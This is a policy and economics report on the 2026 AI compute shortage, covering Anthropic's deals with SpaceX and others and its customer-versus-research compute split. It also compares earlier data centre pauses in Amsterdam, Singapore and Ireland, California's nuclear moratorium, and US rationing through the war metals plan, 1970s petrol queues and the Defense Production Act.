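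SpaceX is an unusual landlord for Anthropic because it trains Grok, a direct competitor to Claude. Gergely estimates that Colossus 1 made up about 45% of SpaceX's capacity when SpaceX rented it out. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX told investors that it would keep training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while Anthropic paid $1.25 billion a month for capacity at both sites. Later deals raise the rent to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered. Either side will soon be able to cancel on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take the chips back if it needed them for Grok. Anthropic therefore has much less security with SpaceX than with Amazon or Google.

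Until November, SpaceX charged $15 or more an hour for each Nvidia Blackwell chip in a small cluster, while large customers such as Anthropic paid about $10 to $12. Start-ups that rent chips and resell the computing were also finding it harder to get enough chips, and some began buying their own, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*, published on 11 November.

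Anthropic plans to reduce its dependence on rivals through Anthropic Direct, under which it will lease chips in data centres that its partners run for it. The partners will have to find the land and the power. Anthropic will therefore depend less on Google's priorities and more on planning boards and grid queues, which the companies that rent it computing capacity have mostly dealt with until now.

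### Customers against researchers

Anthropic limited its customers in the spring while spending most of its compute budget on other things. Tom's Hardware worked out the split from the prospectus:

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
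| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Paying customers' share fell from at most 44% to at most 27%, while the share for research and internal use rose from about half to two-thirds. Epoch AI's figures for all of 2025 fall in between, at $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving customers. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing in the first half of 2026, but that is more than Anthropic's entire compute bill, so it probably includes other research costs.

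Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It could have served twice as much by moving about 40% of its research and internal computing to customers. The limits on customers were therefore partly a choice, though a reasonable one for a company that expects its next model to earn more than its current one. Customers also got more for the money than the falling share suggests. Revenue rose 14-fold while the cost of serving customers slightly more than doubled, partly because Anthropic made its models cheaper to run.

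The company treats compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose the split. The split probably depends on the time of day. Heim notes that user demand peaks when people are awake, while training continues around the clock. So the off-peak hours in the earlier example may not be idle, and customers who move their work to the night may be taking chips from researchers.

Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that training the final versions of models took a small share of research spending at all three. Most of the rest goes to experiments, so a developer that loses research compute can still finish its next model but has fewer ideas to put into it.

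Safety research used only about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in a sample week in July, and 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out itself, Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Safety's true share may be higher, because Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. The figures also cover only one week, which is a short sample.

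*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers regularly publish how they divide their compute and have auditors check the figures, as a way to verify a slowdown in AI development. In its hypothetical example, a developer that slows down cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20% and raises the share for customers to 51%. Such a slowdown would relieve the shortage for customers without new data centres. A moratorium on construction, by contrast, would leave customers and researchers competing for a pool of compute that grows more slowly.

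### Falling rents in November

In late November, the market for rented chips began to loosen. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. One of its sources was Eugene Cheah, head of the start-up Featherless AI, who had just signed leases of three to five years at up to 20% below October's average, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天*. An executive at another company said some multi-year rents had dropped 30% to 40% in a few weeks. At one trading event for chip contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

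SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters to between $10 and $12 per chip-hour, the level large customers were already paying, according to reports collected in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Parekh adds that Anthropic won't renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX is offering to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. Anthropic is also taking newer chips from SpaceX, so returning the old ones may be more an upgrade than a cutback.

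Some AI developers were also renting out spare servers. A broker told The Information that one was a well-known start-up earning tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, according to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*. The start-up had customers, so it had evidently overestimated how much compute it would need.

Chip rents have fallen, but by much less than the 160% that H200 rents rose earlier in the year. An index of actual H200 deals is down 16% from its November peak. If the two sets of figures are comparable, H200 rents are still more than double January's level. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that SemiAnalysis found contract rents for Nvidia's newer B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall for many contracts.

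Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that only small blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper, while large blocks with fast connections were becoming much more expensive. SpaceX rents out large blocks, so he has an interest in making this claim. He also wants to rent GB300 chips himself to run Grok for users, which would free the unrented part of Colossus 2 for training. That plan makes sense if small clusters, which are enough for inference, are plentiful and large ones aren't.

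### What caused the shortage

Much of Anthropic's shortage came from a forecast that was far too low. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen something closer to eightyfold. The eightyfold figure is probably an annualized rate from a shorter period, since first-half revenue was 14 times the previous year's, which was still more growth than the company had planned for.

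The low forecast was more sensible than it looks. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it would have ordered much of what it needed in March 2026 around the start of 2025. In the first half of 2025, it kept only 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers. Extra capacity that could bring in a dollar therefore cost 88 cents, and was worth buying only if the chance of selling it was at least 88%. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar, so a 15% chance was enough.

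This calculation overstates how cautious companies are, because their researchers can use whatever capacity customers don't. But it helps explain how an industry can swing from shortage to surplus in a year. Companies with thin margins order too little compute, the shortage makes compute more profitable, and then they all order a lot at the same time.

Money was a tighter limit in early 2025 than it is now. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Epoch AI's Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

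The supply of chips limited everyone, but it doesn't explain why particular companies ran short. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. Others held the rest, often under contracts that nobody could quickly undo. Colossus 1 was a rare case of a large block of compute becoming available all at once.

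Local moratoria can't have caused the March shortage, because most sites open by then had their permits before the wave of moratoria began in 2025. Slow grid connections are a more plausible political cause. In the spring, the head of a cloud company said all the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for", according to Tech Brew. That could be because of the queue for connections, a shortage of turbines and transformers, or how quickly customers had signed contracts, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

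The fall in rents is further evidence that politics wasn't the main limit in 2026, because it came while Texas was still refusing to connect finished data centres and hundreds of local moratoria were in force. Several things had increased supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that Broadcom doubled its shipments of computing power in Google's AI chips between the second and third quarters. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each chip did more work. A new federal rule that stops Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres will probably send more chips to the United States. If it does, a political decision will have eased the American shortage.

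Politics could matter more for large clusters than for small ones. If Musk is right that rents for large clusters are still rising, the shortage is of sites with tens of thousands of connected chips, which size caps and permit pauses block. Small clusters can go into existing buildings that need no new approval. The gap between rents for large and small clusters would then widen, as frontier training became more expensive and ordinary inference cheaper.

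Restrictions on data centres could help an AI developer that has ordered too much capacity. World Journal reports that, according to The Information, new limits on construction might let Anthropic and OpenAI shrink or escape some of their contracts. Some of Anthropic's terms would allow this. Nscale can charge only for capacity it delivers, and either Anthropic or Lambda can end $34.9 billion of their deal if Lambda doesn't secure a building in time. If a town blocked that building after demand had weakened, Lambda would bear much of the loss and Anthropic might be better off.

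## Earlier pauses: data centres in Amsterdam, Singapore and Ireland, and nuclear plants in California

Most American data centre moratoria are less than a year old, so there is little evidence yet of how they end. Amsterdam, Singapore and Ireland all restricted data centres between 2019 and 2021, and California has barred new nuclear plants since 1976.

### Amsterdam: a halt, a quota and a ban

On 11 July 2019, the councils of Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centres for a year. There were already 34 within 20 kilometres of the centre of Amsterdam, and the local grid company, Liander, thought they could use as much as 37% of the city's energy by 2030, according to Global Construction Review's *Amsterdam declares halt to datacentre construction*. In Haarlemmermeer, data centres used about 18% of all electricity, and parts of the grid were short of capacity,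 according to a notice from the municipal government (Gemeente Haarlemmermeer, 2020).

The councils had few other ways to refuse data centres. The law firm Stibbe's guide, *Increasing control of data centre locations*, explains that a Dutch town can't deny a building permit in a business zone if the building meets the construction rules. Grid companies also had a legal duty to connect new sites, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable. The councils therefore used a "preparatory decision", in which a council announces that it is preparing new zoning and officials withhold permits until the zoning is in place. The official notice, Gemeente Haarlemmermeer's *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2019), set a one-year limit and allowed no appeal.

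Both councils had published draft policies by July 2020, and Amsterdam adopted its final version that December. Amsterdam's policy let data centres' connection capacity in four zones grow by 67 MW a year, or about 670 MW by 2030. New sites had to use energy and water efficiently and reuse their waste heat.

The quota was the lowest growth option the council considered, according to Gemeente Amsterdam (2026), the city's current policy document, but it was still a loose limit. The power that data centres had under contract in the city rose from 60 MW in 2010 to 150 MW in 2024, or about 6 MW a year. The quota allowed about ten times that rate, though the comparison is rough because the quota was set in connection capacity, which is usually larger than contracted power.

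The grid ran out of capacity long before data centres used up the quota. In October 2023 TenneT, which runs the high-voltage network, said it had no room left in the province. Large users can't expect new or bigger connections until about 2032. The council imposed a second halt in November 2023 and replaced the quota in June 2025 with a policy it calls "no, unless". The policy bars any new or expanded data centre that has more than 2,000 square metres of floor space and a connection above about 5 MW. Computable reported that the city will reconsider the policy from 2035.

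The ban exempts most projects that applied before 28 December 2023, and these are large. Techzine's *Microsoft huurt nieuw Amsterdams hyperscale datacenter* reports that six planned data centres would double the electricity use of all those already in the city. One, for Microsoft, consists of three 85-metre towers. Since 2022, a national rule has confined sites above 10 hectares and 70 MW to two areas in the north of the country. The Microsoft project avoided the rule because it had three separate permits, each for a site small enough to comply. The province conceded that the towers could be considered one data centre, but said the plans dated from 2016. Amsterdam's new ban counts clustered buildings together, and American towns with a 25 MW cap may need similar wording.

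A permit no longer guarantees power. In July 2026 the data centre company Equinix got permission for an exempt 80 MW site with four towers, but it will build only one tower for now because TenneT won't have capacity for the rest until about 2036, according to NL Times' *Construction permit granted for massive data center in Amsterdam Zuidoost* (2026). The city had little choice about granting the permit because it had made commitments to Equinix years earlier, and breaking them could have led to large compensation claims, according to Swissinfo's *Ámsterdam da luz verde a un megacentro de datos*.

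According to Techzine, 591 Liander customers were waiting for a new or larger connection. The Dutch regulator's priority list puts safety services, housing, education and health care at the top, but even they can't connect until power is available. The city's data centres had 150 MW under contract in 2024 and used about 100 MW at their peak, keeping the rest for growth and emergencies. Some of the waiting customers could probably connect sooner if data centres had to give up capacity they don't use. One purpose of the minimum-payment contracts that US utilities are adopting is to get data centres to give up such capacity.

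Some of the demand moved north. Microsoft bought 50 hectares in Middenmeer, in one of the two areas where the national rule allows the largest sites. Meta planned a 166-hectare data centre in Zeewolde, a town of about 24,000 people, but gave up in July 2022 after local and national protests. The country's highest administrative court later annulled the zoning plan, so no other company could use it either, according to Tweakers' *Raad van State vernietigt plannen voor toekomstige datacenters in Zeewolde*.

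Dutch data centres kept growing, but more slowly. Their total floor area, about 71% of it in the Amsterdam region, grew 14% in 2020 and 4% in 2023. The restrictions probably contributed, although a full grid would have slowed growth anyway. Data centres used 4.6% of the country's electricity in 2024 (Darroch, 2026, *Campaigners call for Amsterdam to pull plug on giant data centre*).

### Singapore: a contest for a fixed amount of power

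Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, though Data Center Dynamics notes that developers could still build sites already approved. Singapore has little land and strict planning controls. In July 2022 two government agencies, the Economic Development Board and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, announced a contest for a small amount of new capacity. They have now held two such contests.

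| | First contest | Second contest |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 2022 | December 2025 |
| Winners chosen | July 2023 | August 2026 |
| Proposals | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW | 200 MW |
| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel, ST Telemedia |

In the first contest, the judges looked for bids that had the best technology for saving energy and cutting emissions, added to Singapore's international connections and benefited the wider economy, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board. The second contest kept these aims and added an explicit preference for AI. It also required that cooling and other equipment use at most a quarter of a watt for every watt the servers use, and that at least half the power come from green sources, according to the property news site Mingtiandi. All four winners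 will build on Jurong Island, where the government has set aside land for up to 700 MW of data centres.

A contest makes better use of firms' eagerness than a queue does, because waiting benefits nobody, while Singapore's applicants compete partly by offering research partnerships and cleaner power that benefit the country. But more than 20 firms prepared bids each time and only four won, so most of the preparation was wasted. The judges also had to weigh very different benefits against each other. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026) says the winners met its aims "holistically", so a losing firm learns little from it about what to change next time.

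The process has also been slow. In July 2023, the agencies hoped to allocate more capacity within 12 to 18 months, according to Mingtiandi, but the second contest opened 28 months later. The Straits Times' *Equinix to build 6th data centre in Singapore with 348M investment* (2024) reports that Equinix expected to open its 20 MW from the first contest in early 2027. Another 20 MW site, by DayOne, was due to open its first phase in 2026. The first capacity from the contests was therefore due about seven years after the pause began. Two of the 2026 winners expect to be operating by 2029, according to Argus, an energy news service. The agencies will consider whether to hold a third contest in 2028.

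Some of the companies that couldn't build in Singapore looked to neighbouring Johor, in Malaysia. JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* attributes this to scarce land, planning controls and environmental rules, but doesn't give a figure for how much capacity moved. A single 300 MW campus in Johor would exceed all the capacity Singapore has awarded in its contests since 2019.

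Even an exact count of Johor's data centres would overstate the effect of Singapore's pause, because some companies would have chosen Malaysia for its lower building costs alone. Building in Singapore cost $14.53 per watt in 2025, more than anywhere except Tokyo, so a 50 MW site would cost about $730 million. Johor's growth also depends on US policy, since the new US limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in the region could reduce demand there.

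### Ireland: a pause in all but name

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 18% in 2022, according to official figures in The Star's *Ireland data centres consume more power than houses* (2024). The CRU, Ireland's energy regulator, calculated that they accounted for 85% of the growth in the country's electricity demand between 2015 and 2023.

In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator, the CRU, told grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if doing so was consistent with the electricity system's needs. The effect was greatest around Dublin. The CRU said a moratorium would be inappropriate and against government policy, but the law firm William Fry argues that the tests were so demanding that they amounted to a moratorium. The direction lasted four years, although another law firm, Mason Hayes & Curran, describes it as a reactive measure meant for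 the short term.

Electricity use by data centres nevertheless grew every year, a government statistician told IrishCentral. It rose 10% in 2025, compared with 2% for all other users, and reached 23% of the national total, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. Companies with existing connections probably kept adding servers to partly filled data centres, which a limit on new connections doesn't prevent.

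The CRU replaced the direction on 12 December 2025. Data centres with a connection above about 10 MW must now provide new generation on site or nearby that can run on demand, and new renewable power equal to at least 80% of their yearly use, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). Grid operators also have to consider whether the data centre's location is short of power. The data centres' generators must also supply the wider market, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025).

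A data centre that draws a constant 50 MW uses 438 gigawatt-hours a year, and would need 350 gigawatt-hours of that from new renewables. If wind turbines average 30% of their maximum output over the year, this would take about 133 MW of turbines, in addition to the generation that can run on demand. A large technology company can pay for this much more easily than a small Irish firm can. PJM's "connect and manage" proposal was less strict, because it let data centres choose to lose power first instead.

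It is too early to say whether the new terms will bring much capacity, because grid operators had until the end of March 2026 to publish the application process. The CRU doubts that connection rules are enough. It wants the government to plan where data centres should go, how many the country needs and what infrastructure to build for them.

### California: a condition nobody in the state could meet

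California's legislature barred new nuclear plants in 1976 until there was a permanent way to dispose of high-level waste. The state's energy commission must confirm that the federal government has approved a disposal method, and the commission has never been able to do so, according to an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026). Federal law required the government to start accepting spent fuel by 1998. Congress chose a site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, but the project ran into technical, legal and licensing problems.

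The utility PG&E challenged the moratorium, but the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. The court left nuclear safety to the federal government but allowed states to make economic decisions about nuclear plants, and it accepted that the lack of a disposal site could impose unknown costs.

As with the data centre pauses, projects already under way could continue. PG&E opened the two reactors at Diablo Canyon in 1985 and 1986, and they still provide just under 9% of the electricity generated in the state. Nobody has proposed a new plant since the moratorium, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law may not be the only reason, because the problems at older plants also gave investors good reasons to stay away. Humboldt Bay never reopened after 1976 because of earthquake risk and cost, and Rancho Seco, which was unreliable and expensive, closed after a referendum in 1989.

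Rising electricity demand from AI has put pressure on California's nuclear moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026). AB 2647, introduced in February 2026, would have exempted reactor designs the federal government has licensed since 2005. By April, legislators had reduced it to a study of nuclear power's potential. In late September, the governor's office announced that he had signed it (*Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry*, 2026). State agencies may now evaluate new nuclear plants but still can't permit them. Diablo Canyon is due to close by 2030.

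Other states have repealed their restrictions. New Jersey lifted what it called a "de facto moratorium" in April 2026, and its governor cited electricity prices, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* (2026). Illinois legislators voted to end a 30-year ban, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Illinois legislature lifts ban on nuclear energy, funds clean energy*. Neither state had to wait for a national solution to nuclear waste. California's legislators could also repeal their state's 1976 law, but it stays in force while they disagree.

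### What ends a pause

| Place | What had to happen | Who could do it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, 2019 | New zoning policy | The city | Quota from December 2020, then a second halt and a ban |
| Singapore, 2019 | A decision to reopen | The government | Contests from 2022 |
| Ireland, 2021 | New connection terms | The regulator | New terms in December 2025 |
| California, 1976 | Federally approved waste disposal | The federal government | Still in force |

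A clear exit condition helps only if somebody with a reason to end the pause can meet it. California's condition has been clear for 50 years, but no utility or state official can meet it. In Ireland, a developer can now meet the condition by paying for power plants. New York's pause on state permits is closer to Amsterdam's first halt, because it ends when state officials finish a study. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is closer to California's law, because the moratorium would stay in place if Congress couldn't agree on AI safety legislation.

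Officials also need a way to allocate capacity when they lift a pause, and the amount has to match what the grid can supply. Singapore offered 80 MW, assessed the results, and later offered 200 MW. Amsterdam set a yearly quota and designated zones, but it allowed more growth than the network could carry and had to pause again within three years. A US state that ends its pause with generous permits and no new power lines could easily have to do the same.

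A pause causes a smaller loss of compute when neighbouring places accept data centres, but their effect on its length is less certain. Companies that can build nearby have less reason to lobby for reopening, but a government losing investment to a neighbour may reopen sooner to recover some of it. Singapore reopened while firms were considering Johor, and Mingtiandi interpreted the size of Singapore's first award as a sign that computing capacity had become more important to economic competitiveness. This is only one case, and land and power were still scarce enough in Singapore to keep the awards small.

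### How much this says about the United States

The three data centre cases are small by American standards. Singapore's two contests awarded a total of 280 MW, less than 1% of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expects the US to add in 2027. Ireland's data centres drew an average of about 875 MW in 2025, less than the capacity of the Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. Projects that leave markets this small can find room elsewhere. If Texas and several other large states stopped building for years, no neighbour could take all the projects they turned away.

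American officials also control less of the process than Singapore's government does, which can award capacity and set aside an island site for it. A governor in the PJM region could hold a contest for state permits, but couldn't promise the winners a grid connection. Texas could come closer to Singapore's level of control because it has its own grid.

A pause would probably be slow to take effect in the US too. All four governments let approved projects continue, and electricity use by Irish data centres rose throughout the restrictions. Americans who vote for a moratorium to relieve the grid may therefore see data centres' power use keep rising for several years.

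The cases also suggest that pauses caused by a shortage of power last longer than officials first expect. The median American local moratorium is meant to last a year, which may be enough to write rules on noise or zoning. Ireland's short-term measure lasted four years, and Amsterdam's one-year halt led to a ban that the city won't reconsider until 2035. But long pauses become well known, and there may be many short ones, like Mason's in Michigan, that get no attention outside their own county.

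## Wartime metals, petrol queues and the rationing powers governments hold now

Amsterdam, Singapore and Ireland limited new data centres but didn't decide who could use the computing power in existing ones. Governments have sometimes shared out scarce goods themselves. The United States did this with metals in the Second World War and with petrol in the 1970s, and a law from 1950 still gives the president some of the wartime powers.

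### Priority ratings that lost their meaning

When the United States began to rearm in 1940, officials gave urgent military orders a priority rating. A factory had to fill a rated order before unrated or lower-rated ones. It could also pass the rating on to its suppliers, so a mill would have to supply steel for a rated warship before filling lower-priority orders.

Ratings determined which orders were filled first, but nobody had to check that there was enough metal for all of them. Suppose a mill can make 100 tonnes of steel plate a month and has top-rated orders for 60 tonnes and lower-rated orders for 70. The officials in charge of the lower-rated projects will get only 40 tonnes, so they press for a top rating. If they succeed, the mill has 130 tonnes of top-rated orders and must use something other than the ratings to decide which to fill.

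Officials responded by splitting the top rating, A-1, into ten levels from A-1-a to A-1-j, and in 1942 they added AA and AAA ratings above those. The result was priority inflation. Each new grade helped only until too many orders had it, because officials could issue any number of ratings while the supply of metal stayed the same.

The War Production Board, which ran the war economy, also tried having each manufacturer apply for its own metal under the Production Requirements Plan. According to the news magazine Time, the plan eventually failed because of its own red tape. The board's new planner, Ferdinand Eberstadt, produced a replacement six weeks after he started.

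### The Controlled Materials Plan

The board announced Eberstadt's plan on 2 November 1942. It covered carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium, according to the War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942). The plan took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). Every quarter, the board divided the metal among fourteen "claimant agencies", including the War and Navy Departments, the Maritime Commission and the Office of Civilian Supply.

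The plan worked in four steps:

1. Each agency added up the metal its projects would need in each quarter.
2. The board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed parts of it to their subcontractors.
4. A contractor placed an order with a mill and charged it against the allotment.

The important change was in the second step, which limited total allotments to the metal available. If the army wants 70 tonnes, the navy 60 and civilian industry 40, but there are only 100, the board might give them 45, 40 and 15. An admiral who wants more steel for destroyers then has to take it from another navy project or persuade the board to take it from somebody else, whereas before he could get it by calling the destroyers urgent, without anyone else appearing to lose any.

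Some parts, such as electric motors, went into products for many agencies, so no single agency could easily supply the metal for them. Their makers applied directly to the War Production Board instead. In December 1942 the board published a list of these "Class B" products and required a separate application for each class marked with an asterisk. Some of the old paperwork therefore remained, as did priority ratings for goods outside the plan.

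### What the planners needed to know

To set the allotments, the board needed a forecast of the metal supply, a production schedule for every major weapon, and a bill of materials listing the metal in each product. It also needed to know when the metal was required, because steel for a ship has to arrive months before the launch, but steel that arrives too early sits in a yard while another factory goes short.

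In January 1943, after the board had announced the plan, another U.S. Naval Institute article said nobody had yet devised a way to get the facts about requirements. Of the four approaches it described, one relied on the agencies' own estimates, another on the order books of large producers such as Bethlehem Steel, and a third on estimates from every company that used the metal.

All three have problems. Agencies that expect the board to cut their requests have reason to ask for more than they need. Order books double-count demand if a manufacturer places the same order with two mills to be safe, much as data centre developers file duplicate requests for grid connections. Asking every company requires an enormous number of forms, and the previous plan had already failed for that reason.

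*The Paradox of Planning*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, disputes the usual account that the Controlled Materials Plan rescued a failing war economy. It argues that the plan was "too little and too late" to explain the success. Munitions may have been slow to arrive because factories take time to build, and the market did a good deal of the coordination. The dates support some scepticism, since the plan wasn't fully running until nineteen months after Pearl Harbor, when many wartime factories were already open.

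People could misread AI shortages in the same way. Anthropic's shortage eased in May 2026 because the company rented a data centre that SpaceX could spare. If the government had announced an allocation plan in April, people would probably have credited the plan.

In the Korean War, officials again started with ratings and then moved to quotas. From July 1951, a second Controlled Materials Plan replaced what Time described as a "tangle of stopgap priorities". It covered only defence production, and civilian manufacturers had to compete for whatever metal was left. This plan needed much less information than the first because officials didn't have to judge the needs of the whole civilian economy.

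### Petrol in the 1970s

Price controls and lost supply together caused the petrol queues of the 1970s. President Nixon had introduced general price controls in 1971, and oil prices were still controlled when Arab producers stopped exports to the United States in October 1973. The federal government then told suppliers to share out petrol largely according to what customers had bought in 1972. Places that had grown since then got too little, while some holiday areas got more than they needed because people were driving less.

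Price controls left sellers little reason to move the fuel, which caused the misallocation that Albrecht and colleagues measured. *The Welfare Cost of Rationing-By-Queuing Across Markets* (Frech and Lee, 1987) estimated the cost of this misallocation in the American petrol crises.

Several states introduced odd-even rules, which let drivers whose number plates ended in an odd digit buy petrol only on odd dates, and the rest only on even dates. The rule prevented daily topping up, but it didn't limit how much anyone could buy in a week. If half as many drivers came each day and each bought twice as much, the station ran out just as fast. The rule may have helped more by reassuring people, since anyone in the line could see from the number plate in front whether that driver was allowed to buy that day.

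Petrol queues returned in the spring of 1979 after the revolution in Iran cut the country's oil exports. Verleger (1979) found that American crude output in the first quarter matched that of a year earlier, as Alaska made up for a decline elsewhere.

Fear of running out can make such a shortage much worse. If 100 million drivers each keep five more gallons than usual in the tank, they take 500 million gallons out of petrol stations without driving any further. That was more than a day's petrol for the whole country. AI companies do something similar when they rent extra servers in case they can't get them later.

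### Measuring the cost of the queue

In the spring of 1980, price controls let drivers either queue for cheap petrol or pay more to avoid the wait, according to the research-methods newsletter *Value of Time* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2024). *Rationing by waiting and the value of time* (Deacon and Sonstelie, 1985) used this choice in California to estimate how much drivers valued their time. The method uses what people did, which is more reliable than asking them.

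A driver who buys *q* gallons at a saving of *d* dollars per gallon saves *dq* dollars. If the wait is *t* hours, queuing is worthwhile only if the driver values an hour at less than *dq*/*t*. Suppose the saving is 15 cents a gallon and the wait is 15 minutes. Buying 6 gallons saves 90 cents, or $3.60 per hour of waiting, while buying 16 gallons saves $2.40, or $9.60 per hour. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the study.) A driver who refuses to queue for 6 gallons probably values an hour at more than $3.60, and one who queues for 16 gallons values it at less than $9.60. Researchers can narrow this range by observing enough drivers.

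The choice is an imperfect measure, because some people mind waiting in a car less than others do, and a driver may avoid the cheap station in case it runs dry.

The burden of queueing also depends on how drivers change their habits. It takes as long to queue for 5 gallons as for 15, so drivers who aren't worried about running out have reason to let the tank run low and then fill it. But if everyone does so, the queue lengthens. In Barzel's model of queueing, the wait grows until the value of the time spent equals the money saved on the whole purchase, so doubling the purchase doubles the wait. Drivers spend as much time per gallon as before and also have the trouble of running their tanks low.

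Deacon and Sonstelie (1989), in *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting*, estimated that these costs used up 116% of the money that price controls transferred from sellers to buyers. In the earlier example of 100 units, the queue wasted all of the 400 that the low price transferred to buyers. At 116%, it would waste 464, and buyers' total gain would fall from 500 to 436, leaving them worse off as a group than if they had paid the market price.

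### What carries over to compute

Priority inflation is the most direct warning for AI. Anthropic has proposed that the government could require grid connections for projects critical to national security, but almost any frontier developer can argue that its models matter to defence. A priority list for such projects needs a fixed number of places or megawatts. If officials can add projects freely, the list will probably grow until being on it is little better than waiting in the ordinary queue.

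Queues for inference might waste less human time than queues for petrol, because a program can resubmit a request all night. But they would also be worse at selecting the most valuable work. Drivers who barely needed petrol stayed home to avoid the wait, whereas low-value requests would stay in the queue because software loses almost nothing by waiting.

Black markets form when the official price is well below what other buyers would pay. Americans bought wartime petrol with stolen and forged ration coupons, and in October 2026 a rack of banned Nvidia chips reportedly sold in China for nearly five times the normal price. Compute inside a data centre is even easier to resell than petrol, because a company with an allocation can run another company's job on its chips without moving anything. An inspector would have to examine the job itself to notice.

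People's sense of fairness affects which rules they accept. *A Market for Time* (2003) describes an experiment in which randomly chosen people in queues were offered up to $10 to let a stranger cut in. Most agreed, and higher offers made them more likely to agree, but only a small minority took the money. A large offer may have convinced them that the stranger was in a real hurry. Households might likewise accept a hospital getting power first but resent a data centre that paid for the same priority.

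Unlike metal and petrol, compute can't be stored, so an unused hour on a chip is lost. A strict quota would therefore waste capacity whenever its holder didn't use all of it. Cloud companies partly solve this problem by selling idle capacity at a discount, on condition that they can take it back at short notice.

Distance matters much less for compute than for petrol. A user in New York can use chips in Texas, so officials wouldn't need to guess each region's needs as they did in 1973. But a company that lost its American allocation could rent chips abroad, which would be hard to prevent without controls on foreign cloud services.

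The buyers are also fewer and larger, so officials could inspect the main AI developers and cloud companies much more easily than 100 million drivers. However, each company could afford lawyers and lobbyists to fight for a larger share, and a mistake about one company could set back a large part of the industry.

Officials rationing compute would probably find it harder to get the information they need than officials rationing metals did in 1943. A researcher can't calculate in advance how much compute a discovery will take, as an engineer can with the steel for a destroyer. Chips can also switch from medical research to chatbots within minutes, so officials who allocated them by purpose would have to keep checking what they were being used for.

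### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the closest thing the United States now has to the wartime controls. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the original law granted seven powers. Congress let four of them lapse in 1953, including the powers to seize property and to set prices and wages, so the president can't use the Act to confiscate chips or cap the price of compute.

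The remaining powers fall into three parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand supply. Title VII includes voluntary agreements that let companies cooperate on a defence problem with some protection from antitrust law.

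The Defense Production Act is temporary. It lapsed for some weeks in the autumn of 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension to 30 September 2026. A stopgap law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), then moved the expiry date to 11 December. Most of the Act's powers will lapse next week unless Congress extends them again.

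Title I lets agencies put priority ratings on their orders, which then take precedence over lower-rated and unrated work, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. If the Pentagon placed a rated order for 50,000 AI chips, it would still pay for them, but the maker would have to fill that order before its commercial ones. The current system has only two grades, DO and DX, and reserves the higher, DX, for a short list of programmes. Restricting DX is a sensible defence against priority inflation, though it depends on officials keeping the list short.

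Title I also covers allocation, so a president could in principle divide up a scarce material as the Controlled Materials Plan did. The president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't be met otherwise without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced chips might meet the first condition, but the second would be harder to meet while Nvidia could fill military orders without much disruption to its other customers.

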